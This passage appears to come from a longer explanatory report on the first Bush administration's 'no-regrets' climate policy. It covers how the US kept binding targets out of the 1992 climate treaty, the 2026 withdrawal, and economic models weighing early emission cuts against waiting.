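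Hecht and Tirpak write that the Office of Technology Assessment thought the country could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 29 to 33 percent within 25 years "at minimum costs". The office was less optimistic in its own summary, where a cut of that size came from its Tough package, which might save a little money or cost up to 1.8 percent of national output. The cost depended heavily on fuel prices. If oil were $5 a barrel cheaper than forecast, the package would cost about $15 billion more a year.

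The office called its Moderate package "essentially 'no-cost'", which makes it the closest of these estimates to a list of no-regrets measures. It included better insulation, more efficient lighting and motors, and greater use of existing nuclear plants. Even with all of these, carbon dioxide emissions would rise by 15 percent. Some of the Tough measures might also qualify as no-regrets, because the IPCC's definition counts benefits such as cleaner air and energy security, which the office did not put a value on.

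The Congressional Budget Office studied a single policy, a carbon tax, rather than the cheapest possible set of measures. The tax would start at $10 per ton of carbon in 1991 and would add about $13 to the price of a barrel of oil by 2000. The economic loss came partly from the speed of the change. With more time to replace buildings and equipment, the economy might emit 36 percent less carbon dioxide than it otherwise would, at a cost of less than 1 percent of output. The office didn't estimate the benefits of the tax, including cleaner air, so we can't tell from its figures whether a smaller tax would have been a no-regrets measure.

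The trillions in the Council of Economic Advisers' estimate are the total cost over more than a century. *Greenbacks for the Greenhouse?*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, traces the figures to the economists Alan Manne and Richard Richels. It equates the lower figure to about 17 percent of US national output, but this compares a cost spread over 110 years with one year's output. The article also describes the cost as global, although the title of Manne and Richels's paper says the analysis is for the United States.

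Much of the disagreement came from a long-running dispute between engineers and economists over whether energy savings could be free. Energy-efficiency advocates at the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE) sided with the engineers. *Profitably Stabilizing Climate* (1992), an editorial from the Rocky Mountain Institute (RMI), did too. It argued that economic models relied on how people had responded to energy prices before the newest techniques existed. But a National Academies panel warned that some costs never appear in a market price, such as the inconvenience of giving up driving to work. At the Harvard meeting, one participant cited an industry estimate that cheap measures could save 24 percent of US electricity. Another replied that the cost of such measures must then be political, not economic. Both could be right, since a measure can save money overall and still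 be hard to get people to adopt.

How many measures count as no-regrets depends on how large these savings really are, so two officials who disagree about them could both promise to do everything that pays for itself and mean very different amounts of action. An official who believes in large free savings can support many new efficiency standards and programs within a no-regrets policy, while one who doubts that the savings exist will find little to add beyond laws passed for other reasons. Much of the 1991 strategy fits the second view.

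The choice of gases also helps explain how the administration could forecast that no-regrets measures would keep emissions stable while warning that a target might cost trillions. The forecast included CFCs, while the cost estimate was for cutting carbon dioxide. In the illustration, if emissions of everything except CFCs grew by 15 percent, as carbon dioxide would under the Moderate package, the total would still fall by about 14 percent. Without credit for the CFC cuts, the same measures would fall well short of stabilizing emissions.

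## How did the United States keep binding targets out of the 1992 treaty?

The United States kept binding targets out of the climate treaty mainly by refusing to compromise. European governments wanted a treaty that included the Americans, who produced nearly a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide, and President Bush would not promise to attend the signing until he had a text he could accept. The no-regrets policy let his negotiators offer a national plan of measures the country chose for itself instead of a target. In April 1992 the administration's own analysts found that such measures would bring emissions close to the level the Europeans wanted, but the White House still refused to promise that level.

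### A plan in place of a target

In December 1990 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate the treaty in time for the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, 18 months later. The committee's first session, at Chantilly in February 1991, achieved little. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said global warming was "now moving faster than these negotiations". Hecht and Tirpak count 76 speakers in the first three days, and delegates spent much of the remaining time on procedure and elections.

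At Chantilly the Americans called for the first time for a treaty by the Rio summit, but they wanted only a framework convention. A State Department memo of August 1989, described by the National Security Archive (2026), had also recommended a framework like the Vienna Convention, under which the parties would use later scientific findings to develop "future response protocols". American diplomats were still asking for the same kind of treaty in 1991, but by then, Hecht and Tirpak write, no one in the administration was prepared to endorse binding protocols or reduction targets.

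The United States offered to prepare a national plan within a year of signing that would describe in detail its programs for reducing emissions. It could fill such a plan with no-regrets measures, whatever its emissions turned out to be.

European governments pressed for a commitment to stabilize emissions by 2000, though their national aims varied. Germany planned to cut carbon dioxide by 25 to 30 percent from 1987 levels by 2005, which most observers thought possible only because of the windfall it expected from reunification. France intended to hold emissions at 2 metric tons per person. Britain aimed to return to its 1990 level by 2005, five years after the date Europe wanted in the treaty.

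Hecht and Tirpak suspect that many of these governments adopted targets to show leadership by challenging the United States. Dan Reifsnyder, a State Department negotiator, later called targets "political genius" because they gave the public a simple test of a country's commitment and "required no painstaking feasibility analysis". Although Hecht and Tirpak were American officials themselves, they also report a better reason for targets, which is that European environment ministers hoped to use them to move their own trade and finance ministries toward greener policies. A target used this way gives a government a reason to look for measures it hasn't yet found.

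### Two failed compromises

In June 1991 Michael Heseltine, the British environment secretary, went to Washington to promote a deal in which Europe would accept the comprehensive approach, excluding CFCs, if the Americans accepted phased targets. The administration turned the offer down, which showed that it objected to limits themselves, even if countries could meet them flexibly.

Japan proposed a different bargain, known as "pledge and review". After ratifying the treaty, each country would state exactly what it would do to limit emissions, and an international team would check its progress from time to time. Britain and France supported the idea. Environmental groups called it "hedge and retreat", and the developing countries' negotiating bloc, the Group of 77, declared it dead in its existing form. Much of it still ended up in the final treaty, which requires national programs and regular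 reports and has other countries review them.

### Would Bush go to Rio?

In February 1992, four months before the summit, Bush had still not agreed to attend. According to The Conversation, the administration said he would stay away if the treaty contained targets and timetables. Negotiators from other governments had seen the Convention on the Law of the Sea languish for almost a decade without the United States, which made them more willing to compromise.

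The threat may have been weaker than it looked. Bush was running for re-election in November, and by late April officials were telling reporters that he would probably go to Rio and would feel he had to play a positive role there. The Europeans might have gained something by holding out longer. But Hecht and Tirpak say the Europeans agreed to a compromise only after it became "abundantly clear" to them, in the two weeks before the final session, that the American position would not change.

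### The April 1992 estimate

On April 24, six days before the final session, the administration sent other governments a new estimate that programs already under way or proposed would cut American emissions in 2000 by 125 to 200 million metric tons of carbon, or 7 to 11 percent below earlier projections. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Says It Can Cut Output of Carbon Dioxide Further* (1992) lists savings of 75 to 108 million tons from more efficient use of electricity. Switching from oil to natural gas, improving transportation and other parts of the national energy strategy would save another 87 to 121 million.

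Those savings add up to 162 to 229 million tons. Analysts subtracted about 30 to 37 million tons for a "rebound effect", in which more efficient technology leads people to use more energy. This deduction was cautious, but the estimate also generously counted some measures that Congress had not yet passed.

Officials told the newspaper that the country would still miss stabilization by 1.5 to 5.5 percent after these cuts. Hecht and Tirpak put the shortfall at up to 6 percent. These percentages imply a gap of roughly 25 to 95 million tons, less than the lowest estimate of what the programs would save. An aide to Henry Waxman, the Democratic congressman who chaired the House subcommittee on health and the environment, concluded that "stabilization can be achieved" and that programs to achieve it were in place.

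The numbers were a compromise. Some EPA officials thought that measures under way or already promised could stabilize emissions, while the Energy Department expected significantly higher emissions. Still, by the administration's own figures, measures it considered worth taking anyway would provide most of the reductions needed to stabilize emissions. The target had seemed likely to cost a great deal, but now it appeared to require only modest further effort.

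### The White House reply

Senior officials were not persuaded. They argued that population growth, economic growth or world fuel prices could push emissions toward the high end of the projections, and that a binding promise might then require the United States to adopt major policies with unforeseen economic consequences. They also still doubted that the Europeans could keep their promises.

Arithmetic supports the first part of this argument. If emissions grew half a percentage point a year faster than forecast between 1992 and 2000, they would end up about 4 percent higher than forecast. That is around 65 million tons, or between a third and a half of the savings expected from the programs. Events also supported it. In 2000, American greenhouse gas emissions were almost 14 percent above their 1990 level, more than twice the worst shortfall in the April estimate. This shows that officials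 were right not to treat the projection as a safe prediction. It doesn't show what would have happened under a binding target, because a target is meant to make a government do more when emissions rise.

The argument is weaker as a reason to refuse every kind of limit. It applies best to a fixed level in a single year, which a country could miss because of one cold winter or a fall in the oil price. Negotiators could have reduced that risk by averaging emissions over several years, as the Kyoto Protocol later did, or by letting a country pay for cuts elsewhere. Norway had proposed an emissions clearinghouse along these lines in September 1991, and the treaty includes a version of it called "joint implementation". Britain had already offered to phase targets in. Hecht and Tirpak record no American offer to accept a limit on any of these terms.

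Officials also counted only one side of the risk. If growth was faster than expected, a binding target would impose the cost of extra cuts on the economy, but without a target the extra emissions would enter the atmosphere. Which is worse depends on how much damage those emissions do, and the White House didn't address that in the reply Hecht and Tirpak report.

The April estimate therefore shows how no-regrets became a limit on action. Even the most favorable figure fell a few percent short of the target, and closing that gap might have required a measure with a net cost. The White House could have treated the listed measures as a minimum, accepted the target, and looked for further reductions. Instead, it refused to promise more than those measures were certain to achieve.

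### What Article 4.2 says

Michael Howard, who had just succeeded Heseltine, flew to Washington in April to find wording that both sides could sign. British negotiators drafted it at the State Department. Bush approved the text and telephoned other leaders to ask for their support. Canada, Australia and France backed it as the best they could get if they wanted Bush to come to Rio, and many European governments accepted it reluctantly. Hecht and Tirpak mistakenly date the end of the talks to April 11. The British prime minister, John Major, told Parliament that the committee had unanimously adopted the treaty on May 9 (Hansard (1992)).

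The compromise is in Article 4.2, which applies to developed countries. Paragraph (a) begins with an obligation that each of them "shall adopt national policies" and take measures to limit its emissions and protect its sinks, but it doesn't specify which policies or how large the reductions must be. These measures are supposed to show that developed countries are taking the lead in changing long-term emissions trends.

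The date comes next, in a subordinate clause. Countries adopt their policies "recognizing" that a return to "an earlier level" of emissions by the end of the decade "would contribute" to changing those trends. A country can recognize that something would help without promising to do it, and the clause doesn't specify the earlier level. The paragraph then lists circumstances to take into account, including each country's starting point, economic structure, available technology and need for "strong and sustainable economic growth". A government that missed the level could cite almost any of these as the reason.

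The year 1990 appears only in paragraph (b), which is about reporting. Each developed country must send information on its policies "with the aim of returning" emissions "individually or jointly to their 1990 levels". The paragraph requires countries to report, and gives the return to 1990 levels as the purpose of reporting. Because countries may pursue the aim jointly, one country's emissions can rise if another's fall.

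The two paragraphs therefore require countries to adopt policies and report on them, but not to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. If a country adopted policies and reported on them honestly but its emissions still rose, it would miss the aim without violating the article.

The wording also settled the dispute over how to count emissions. It covers all greenhouse gases and sinks, as the Americans had wanted, but excludes CFCs and the other gases controlled by the Montreal Protocol.

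Major told Parliament that the treaty committed developed countries to policies "aimed at" returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. This was accurate, though a listener might have heard a firmer promise than the text contains. A later legal article, *The U.S. Performance in Achieving Its 1992 Earth Summit Global Warming Commitments*, counts promises to reduce emissions among the commitments the United States made. The article is right that the treaty had legal force, but the treaty's wording better supports reading the target as an aim than as a promise. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) calls the target "non-binding", as does the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress.

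### What the United States accepted

The administration did give way on financial aid. One of its three original worries was that a treaty would lead to large payments to poorer countries, which argued that industrialized nations had caused the problem and should help them deal with it. In February 1992, after officials at the Treasury, the EPA and the budget office urged a change, Bush agreed that developing countries needed financial help to take part. The United States pledged $50 million to the Global Environment Facility, a fund linked to the World Bank, and $25 million for studies to help countries measure their emissions and consider ways to reduce them.

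The United States also accepted duties that lasted beyond the first plan. Every party has to publish inventories of its emissions and sinks and keep its national program up to date. Article 3.3 says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone precautionary measures, and that measures should be cost-effective. A government that refused all costly measures because the science was uncertain would find it hard to reconcile that policy with the principle on uncertainty, though it could cite the one on cost-effectiveness in its defense.

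When Bush signed the treaty in Rio on June 12, he called it a "landmark agreement". He said it required countries to "formulate, implement, and publish national programs", and he repeated the estimate that the American plan would cut yearly emissions by 125 to 200 million tons. He measured this cut against projected levels for 2000 and did not mention 1990 levels. Because emissions were projected to rise, a plan could count as a reduction even if it let them grow. Bush also invited other industrialized countries to present and review their plans by January 1, which he called a "prompt start". This put some pressure on governments that had announced targets without saying how they would meet them.

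The no-regrets estimates had not persuaded the White House to accept a binding target, but they helped the treaty through the Senate in October. The Congressional Research Service attributes American ratification partly to the treaty's non-binding aim and partly to analyses suggesting that the country could make the necessary cuts at little or no cost. Senators worried about the cost, competition from abroad and how little developing countries had to do, but the voluntary goal satisfied them. One senator, in *1992 Senate Ratification UNFCC Rio Treaty* (1992), praised Bush for "a thoughtful, reasoned response in the face of shrill rhetoric". The United States became the first industrialized country to ratify.

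In December the administration published its first national plan under the treaty. It consisted mainly of emissions estimates and descriptions of existing activities, with research the largest part. It also relied on the Energy Policy Act, which Congress had passed that autumn largely in response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Once again, most of what the country reported as climate policy had been started for other reasons.

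### From Rio to Kyoto

Critics thought the treaty had lost its substance. Paul Hohnen of Greenpeace, quoted in Green Left's *Climate accord leaves loopholes, say environmentalists*, blamed Bush for an agreement that "only encourages governments to wriggle out of any meaningful action". The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Convention on Climate* defended it as the start of a process that could lead to firmer commitments, and pointed out that the original ozone convention had been even weaker.

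For most developed countries, the defenders proved right about the process. At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties reviewed Article 4.2(a) and (b) and found them "not adequate". In the Berlin Mandate, they agreed to negotiate commitments for the period after 2000. Wold, Hunter and Powers (2013) note in *Climate Change and the Law* that the draft called for "quantifiable emissions limitation and reduction objectives", a new name for targets and timetables. Developing countries would take on no new commitments.

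The United States, now under President Bill Clinton, resisted binding limits at Berlin but agreed to negotiate. In 1996 the parties agreed that the new limits should be legally binding. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required developed countries to cut emissions to an average of 5 percent below 1990 levels, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*. The US target was a 7 percent cut, averaged over 2008 to 2012. Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, which had already set conditions that the protocol did not meet. George W. Bush abandoned the protocol in 2001.

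The ozone pattern did repeat, but the second stage took five years to follow instead of two, and the United States stayed out of it. The administration had kept limits out of the framework, which delayed them for other countries but did not prevent them. The delay mattered most in the United States, where the voluntary goal for 2000 remained the only emissions goal in a climate treaty the country had ratified.

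### The 2026 withdrawal

On January 7, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the treaty, along with the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies (World Resources Institute, *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC*, 2026). No other country has announced that it wants to withdraw (Carbon Brief, *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*).

The order did not end American membership, because under Article 25 a withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN receives written notice. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) dates that notice to February 27, 2026. As of December 2026, the United States is still a party, and its membership will end on February 27, 2027 unless it withdraws the notice first.

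American law is less clear about whether a president can leave a treaty that the Senate approved without asking the Senate again. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, courts dismissed challenges to earlier withdrawals by Jimmy Carter and George W. Bush without settling the question. In E&E News' *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, legal scholars said that anyone who sued over the withdrawal from the 1992 treaty would probably struggle to show the personal injury needed for standing, the right to bring a case.

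The first Bush administration made sure the 1992 treaty contained no binding limits on emissions, so leaving it will not free the United States from any. Leaving will end the duties the administration did accept, which were to publish inventories and programs and to help pay for other countries' efforts. It will also make it harder for a later president to rejoin the 2015 Paris Agreement, because only parties to the 1992 treaty can join.

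## Does it make sense to stop at measures that pay for themselves?

Stopping at measures that pay for themselves usually doesn't make sense. In 1992 the White House refused to promise more than measures it considered worth taking anyway, and those were a sensible place to start. But a measure that costs a little more than it saves can still be worth taking if it also reduces the risk of serious damage. A government can justify refusing every such measure only if it expects emissions cuts not to help the climate, or if it would gain more by waiting for better information. In the 1990s, economists used computer models to test the case for waiting. Most of their results supported small early cuts beyond the no-regrets measures, though several also supported postponing expensive cuts.

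### The rule

For any measure, let C be its cost to society and let B be its benefits apart from the climate, such as lower fuel bills and cleaner air. Let E be its expected climate benefit, which is the damage it would prevent multiplied by the chance that this damage would otherwise happen. A government can then apply either of two tests:

no-regrets test: B ≥ C

cost-benefit test: B + E ≥ C

As long as E is not negative, any measure that passes the no-regrets test also passes the cost-benefit test, so a government is right to take all of them. But some measures pass only the cost-benefit test. Suppose a program to replace old boilers costs $100 million and saves $90 million in fuel. It fails the no-regrets test by $10 million. If it would also prevent $50 million of damage in the event of serious warming, it is worth taking whenever the chance of serious warming is at least 20 percent.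 An official who thinks the chance is 30 percent but refuses the program is acting as if the chance were below 20 percent.

Refusing every measure that fails the no-regrets test requires a much stronger assumption, that the expected climate benefit is practically zero. The cost of cutting emissions rises gradually, from measures that save money, through measures that break even, to expensive ones. Some measure just past the break-even point therefore probably costs society only slightly more than it returns, and even a small expected climate benefit would justify it. Doubt about the science reduces the expected benefit, but not to zero unless the doubter is certain that warming is harmless or that the cuts would have no effect on it.

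The IPCC pointed out in its 2001 assessment that even a society with no particular aversion to risk can rationally insure against climate damage, "simply because" the insurance costs less than the damage it is expected to avoid. The panel contrasted this with a stronger form of precaution, in which nations do whatever is necessary to limit damage in the worst possible case. Someone can reject the stronger form as extreme and still have a reason to go beyond no-regrets measures.

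### A worked example

The table below compares policies by total cost, which is the net cost of a policy plus the climate damage that remains after it. The figures are invented and could be in billions of dollars.

| Policy | Cost without serious warming | Cost with serious warming | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regrets measures only | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Moderate cuts | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Strict cuts | 40 | 60 | 40 |

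Regret here is the difference between what a policy costs and what the best policy would have cost in hindsight. Without serious warming, the best policy is to take only no-regrets measures, at a cost of 0. Moderate cuts then have a regret of 10, and strict cuts have a regret of 40. With serious warming, the best policy is strict cuts, at a cost of 60. Moderate cuts again have a regret of 10, but taking only no-regrets measures has a regret of 40.

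Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the policy whose worst regret is smallest. In this example, it selects moderate cuts, which have a worst regret of 10, compared with 40 for each of the other policies. The "no regrets" policy therefore ties for the largest regret in the table. It is called "no regrets" because it avoids spending money on a false alarm, but people could still regret having done too little. In his 1990 speech to the governors, Baker also did not consider that his prudent steps might be much too small.

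Minimax regret has well-known weaknesses, though. It ignores how likely each outcome is, so it would select moderate cuts even if the chance of serious warming were one in a thousand. It also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds a crash program that costs 45 without serious warming and 20 with it. The lowest possible cost under serious warming falls from 60 to 20, and the worst regrets become 80 for no-regrets measures only, 50 for moderate cuts, 40 for strict cuts and 45 for the crash program. The rule now selects strict cuts instead of moderate ones, even though neither policy has changed and the rule doesn't select the crash program.

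Officials who are willing to estimate the chance of serious warming can compare expected costs instead. If that chance is p, the expected cost is 100p for no-regrets measures alone, 10 + 60p for moderate cuts and 40 + 20p for strict cuts. No-regrets measures alone are cheapest when p is below 25%, moderate cuts when it is between 25% and 75%, and strict cuts when it is above 75%.

A skeptic can therefore defend stopping at no-regrets measures without claiming that warming is impossible. If p is 10 percent, stopping there has an expected cost of 10, compared with 16 for moderate cuts. But this defense holds only against the two packages in the table. A smaller package that cost 1 without serious warming and 85 with it would have an expected cost of 9.4, slightly less than stopping.

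### The case for waiting

The best defense of the administration's policy is that a government can take the free measures now, pay for research, and decide on the costly measures when it knows more. If it builds expensive equipment today and warming turns out to be mild, it can't get the money back. The table leaves out the option of waiting to learn more because it assumes that the government has to choose once and for all.

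Suppose the chance of serious warming in the example is 30 percent. Making moderate cuts immediately then has an expected cost of 28. A government could instead take only no-regrets measures for ten years, learn whether warming is serious, and make cuts only if it is. If the delay raises the total cost in the serious case from 70 to 80, waiting has an expected cost of 24 and is the better choice. Waiting remains better unless the delay raises that total above about 93.

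Economists call this advantage option value. If V is the value of keeping the decision open, a measure is worth taking now only if B + E ≥ C + V. It can then be reasonable to refuse every measure with a net cost, even when E is well above zero, as long as V is at least as large as E for each of them.

The economist Charles Kolstad tested this argument in a chapter of *Integrative Assessment of Mitigation, Impacts, and Adaptation to Climate Change* (Nakicenovic, Nordhaus and colleagues, 1994). He wrote that the Bush administration's "go-slow" approach could "generously be attributed" to a belief that rapid learning made it best to wait. He contrasted this with the argument of environmentalists, including Vice President Al Gore, that carbon dioxide in the air is just as hard to take back as money spent on equipment.

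Kolstad used DICE, William Nordhaus's model, which joins a simple world economy to a simple climate. He assumed a 20 percent chance that damage would be five times Nordhaus's estimate and an 80 percent chance that there would be none. The government could learn more over two decades. With future welfare discounted at 1 percent a year, the best cut in emissions for 1995 was 15 percent without learning. It fell to 7 percent if learning was very fast and equipment lasted forever. If the government could undo its investments for free, learning made almost no difference to the best cut.

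In Kolstad's model, the lasting effect of emissions didn't change the best cut at all. Kolstad explains that a government that has emitted too much can usually make up for it by cutting more later, unless it would need to push emissions below zero. A government that has built too much equipment may well want to undo the investment but can't. One decade's emissions also add little to the gas already in the air. When Kolstad set cuts at either 0 or 15 percent for two decades and then let the model return to the best path, temperatures over the next century hardly differed.

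These results are the best support for the administration's policy in this literature, but they support a smaller cut rather than no cut. Kolstad acknowledged that readars might conclude that "George Bush was right" and wrote that this was the wrong interpretation. He recommended measures that a government can reverse, such as a carbon tax of $20 a ton for five or ten years, which it could then renew or let expire. Such a tax could easily fail the no-regrets test, but because a legislature can repeal it, V is close to zero and the value of waiting is no reason to refuse it. Kolstad also left catastrophes out of his conclusion and noted that the answer might change if damage rose sharply past a threshold.

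The case for waiting also depends on how long the wait would be, and critics thought the Marshall Institute's estimate of three to five years was optimistic. *Beyond Rio* (Stone 1992) cites the geochemist Wallace Broecker, who expected no firm answer before the first decade of the twenty-first century. A government that waits ten years and learns nothing faces the same decision with less time to carry it out. Bush's promise of regular reassessments fits the case for waiting if some finding would have led the administration to pay for further measures.

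### What happens while a government waits

Companies keep building while a government waits, a point central to *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement* (Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade, 1997). Cars, appliances, refineries and power stations last between 10 and 40 years, and buildings and transport networks can affect emissions for more than 50. Without policies to promote them, new energy sources had taken about 50 years to grow from 1 percent to half of their eventual potential. A coal plant that opens during a ten-year wait may have decades of use left when the government decides emissions must fall quickly. The government then has to close the plant early or make deeper cuts elsewhere.

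The long life of equipment therefore supports both sides. Stopping at no-regrets measures avoids the cost of building low-carbon plants too early if warming is mild, but it risks the cost of having built too many coal plants if warming is serious. It is also cheaper to choose a clean plant at the start than to replace a dirty one later. A company that was going to build anyway pays only the difference between the two, whereas replacing a working plant wastes its remaining useful life.

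The gases stay in the air longer than the plants that emit them stay in use. Lempert, Schlesinger and Hammitt, in another chapter of the volume edited by Nakicenovic and colleagues, put the average time that added carbon dioxide stays in the air at 230 years. Kolstad's finding that emissions hardly matter over a decade or two doesn't justify waiting indefinitely, because each decade adds a small amount and very little of it goes away before the next.

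### Insurance with a moderate premium

Alan Manne and Richard Richels, whose cost estimates had already entered the American debate, treated climate policy as insurance in *Buying greenhouse insurance* (1992). They looked for the cheapest combination of emissions cuts, new technology and scientific research, given that nobody knows how serious the problem is. They considered spending on technology very important. In an earlier article, which Stone cites, they projected that carbon limits would reduce American consumption by roughly 5 percent a year, but thought a strong research program might cut the total cost by several trillion dollars.

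A research program of this kind is a clear case of hedging. It makes acting later much cheaper, but a strict no-regrets policy would exclude any part of it that didn't pay for itself in other ways. The administration did spend heavily on climate science, which also produced information mainly useful for deciding what to do about warming. The government was therefore already paying for one kind of hedge while the no-regrets principle ruled out others.

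Manne and Richels later worked with Robert Mendelsohn on a model called MERGE, which Nakicenovic and colleagues include in their volume. They compared two carbon taxes that both rise by 5 percent a year from 2000. One starts at $5 a ton, and the other starts at $1 and takes about thirty years to reach $5. Carbon dioxide in the air peaks at 550 parts per million with the higher tax and approaches 800 with the lower one. With the higher tax, carbon-free fuel becomes cheaper thirty years sooner than synthetic fuel made from coal. The comparison shows that a difference of a few dollars at the start can matter a great deal when the tax keeps rising, though it doesn't by itself show that the higher tax is worth its cost.

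### A cheap decade, then real cuts

*A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change* (Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger, 1992) compared two policies for 1992 to 2002. Governments only save energy under the moderate policy, but also begin switching to cleaner fuels under the aggressive one. The study assumes that after 2002 they know how sensitive the climate is and how much warming is tolerable, and follow the cheapest path that keeps warming within that limit.

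The better start depends on what they learn. If doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by 2.5°C, the moderate start is cheaper if the tolerable warming is above 2.1°C, and the aggressive start is cheaper below that. The dividing line is 2.9°C if doubling causes 4.5°C of warming, and 0.9°C if it causes only 0.5°C.

In the updated version of the model in Nakicenovic and colleagues, the three researchers gave costs in dollars. They assumed that saving energy costs $5 per ton of carbon avoided, which makes it a low-regret measure in practice. If doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide causes 2.5°C of warming and the limit on warming is 3°C, the moderate start costs $13 billion a year over the following century and the aggressive start costs $22 billion. If the limit is 1.5°C, the moderate start costs $249 billion a year and the aggressive start costs $227 billion.

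The calculation used on the invented figures also works on these. The aggressive start has a regret of $9 billion a year if the limit turns out to be 3°C, and the moderate start has a regret of $22 billion if it turns out to be 1.5°C. If those are the only two possibilities, the aggressive start is the minimax-regret choice. It also has the lower expected cost if the chance of needing the stricter limit is above about 29 percent.

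The researchers emphasized how small these differences are. Learning that the limit is 1.5°C raises the cost by more than $200 billion a year, whichever start the government chose, while the choice of start changes it by $9 billion to $22 billion. Abrupt changes in the climate system had little effect on this comparison. For example, when the researchers assumed that forests and oceans would suddenly absorb far less carbon dioxide after 1.5°C of warming, the cost of the moderate start with a 3°C limit rose from $13 billion to $31 billion a year, but the gap between the two starts shrank from $9 billion to $7 billion.

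This is good evidence for the administration's view that a decade of only cheap measures would do little harm, but it doesn't support stopping at those measures. In the moderate policy, governments begin switching fuels in 2002 and go as fast as the limit requires, so the cheap measures are only the minimum until then. The model also assumes that ten years are enough to learn the right limit. The researchers warned that knowledge might not be much better after ten years, and that the less policymakers expect to learn, the more they should favor the aggressive start.

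In *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare* (1993), Robert Lempert and James Hammitt rejected early targets, but they didn't accept no-regrets as a limit. They thought the argument over targets and timetables was a distraction from more important near-term steps: research on cleaner technology, reform of institutions and technical help for developing countries. In their model with Schlesinger, research cut the long-term cost roughly in half. This result partly reflects their assumptions that research would cost little and would narrow the cost gap between clean and dirty equipment by 2 percent a year.

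### The dispute over timing

By 1996 the debate had moved from whether to cut emissions to when. In *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) worked out new emissions paths to the carbon dioxide levels the IPCC had considered for stabilization, from 350 to 750 parts per million, taking into account the world's dependence on fossil fuels. A country can reach the same final concentration by cutting early or by cutting later and faster. Hourcade (2010) explains that economic models tend to favor cutting later when the goal is known in advance and fairly loose, such as 550 parts per million, because delay avoids scrapping equipment early and discounting makes future costs count for less. At 5 percent a year, a dollar spent twenty years from now counts as about 38 cents today.

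Many readers took the 1996 paper as support for doing little in the near term. Ha-Duong and colleagues replied the next year, just before the Kyoto conference. They objected that existing models made the energy system look too easy to change and that nobody knew the right goal. In their own model, leaving out technical progress and economic growth, the cost of cuts in a given year is proportional to

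x² + D²A²

where x is the fraction by which emissions are below their expected level, A is how much that fraction has risen during the year, and D is the number of years the energy system takes to change. The A² term makes haste expensive. Suppose a country wants to reach a 20 percent cut. If it takes twenty years, cutting one more percentage point each year, the yearly values of A² add up to 20 units. If it waits ten years and then cuts two points a year for ten years, they add up to 40. Starting late doubles the cost of adjustment, before discounting.

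The researchers tried values of 20 and 50 years for D and discount rates of 3 and 5 percent. Their manuscript gives these results:

| Limit on carbon dioxide, in parts per million | Best cut in 2020, beyond no-regrets measures | Extra total cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 450, known from the start | 19–24% | 25–72% |
| 550, known from the start | 3–7% | 2–10% |
| 450, 550 or 650, equally likely, known in 2020 | 9–14% | – |

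The results with a known CO2 limit of 550 ppm confirm that delay costs little when the goal is loose. But if the limit could be 450, 550 or 650 ppm, with an average of 550, the best cut is at least twice as large as when 550 is certain, under the same assumptions. The cut is larger because a government that prepares for 650 and then finds it needs 450 has to change its energy system in a hurry, which costs much more than the money wasted by preparing for 450 when 650 would have been enough.

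Slow learning strengthened the case for early cuts. With D at 50 years and a 3 percent discount rate, the best cut in 2020 was 14 percent if the answer came that year and 21 percent if it came in 2035. This fits with Kolstad's earlier finding that fast learning is a reason to do less now. If scientists' disagreement about the climate is likely to last, it is a reason to start earlier, though people often used such disagreement in 1990 to argue for delay.

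All the percentages in the table are on top of what no-regrets measures could achieve. Only one of the model's cases had a best cut of zero in 2020, and it combined a known limit of 650 with an alternative formula for costs. The model's weak point is the limit. The model requires the world to stay within it at any price, and gives each of the three possible limits an equal chance. Dumas (2004) notes that near-term policy in such studies depends on the final limit, and that it is difficult to justify a particular one. Someone who thinks that 450 will never be necessary can accept the rest of the model and still conclude that there is little hurry.

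Later studies disagree about how much extra caution the worst cases justify. Yohe reports in *Hedging and tolerable windows* that a group compared several models and found that hedging against very damaging but unlikely outcomes added only a small premium to the best carbon tax. But Yohe's own results seemed to support unusually severe short-term cuts when the aim was to keep both the speed and the amount of warming within tight bounds. Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2024), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, used methods from finance and concluded that the risk of high damage in the distant future justifies stringent cuts soon. Even a small premium is enough to take a government past no-regrets measures.

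### Can the insurance cost too much?

*Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets* (2000), by Jonathan Adler and colleagues at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group in Washington, objected to comparing climate policy with insurance. It argued that an insurance policy isn't worth buying if the premium exceeds the protection. The paper was aimed mainly at the Kyoto Protocol. It estimated that meeting the protocol's limits could cost the United States as much as 2 percent of national output, and it cited a study co-authored by Nordhaus in which the protocol's costs were about seven times its benefits. It also argued that stabilizing greenhouse gas concentrations would require cutting worldwide emissions by 60 to 80 percent, while Kyoto placed no limits on developing countries.

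Adler and colleagues also criticized Stephen Schneider, the climatologist who had argued for margins of safety in the 1970s. Schneider compared inaction to betting your life savings, which you shouldn't do even with the odds in your favor. They replied that this comparison ignores the risks of restricting energy use, which slows growth and leaves people poorer and less able to cope with disasters of any kind.

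This is a sound objection to strong precaution, and calling a policy "insurance" is not enough to justify it. In the worked example, strict cuts cost 40 if warming is mild, and ignoring that column would be as much a mistake as ignoring the other. The objection also creates a problem for no-regrets. Adler and colleagues suggested that a modest warming, mostly in winter and at night, might do more good than harm. If that were true, E would be negative, and a measure that only just paid for itself in fuel savings could leave people worse off.

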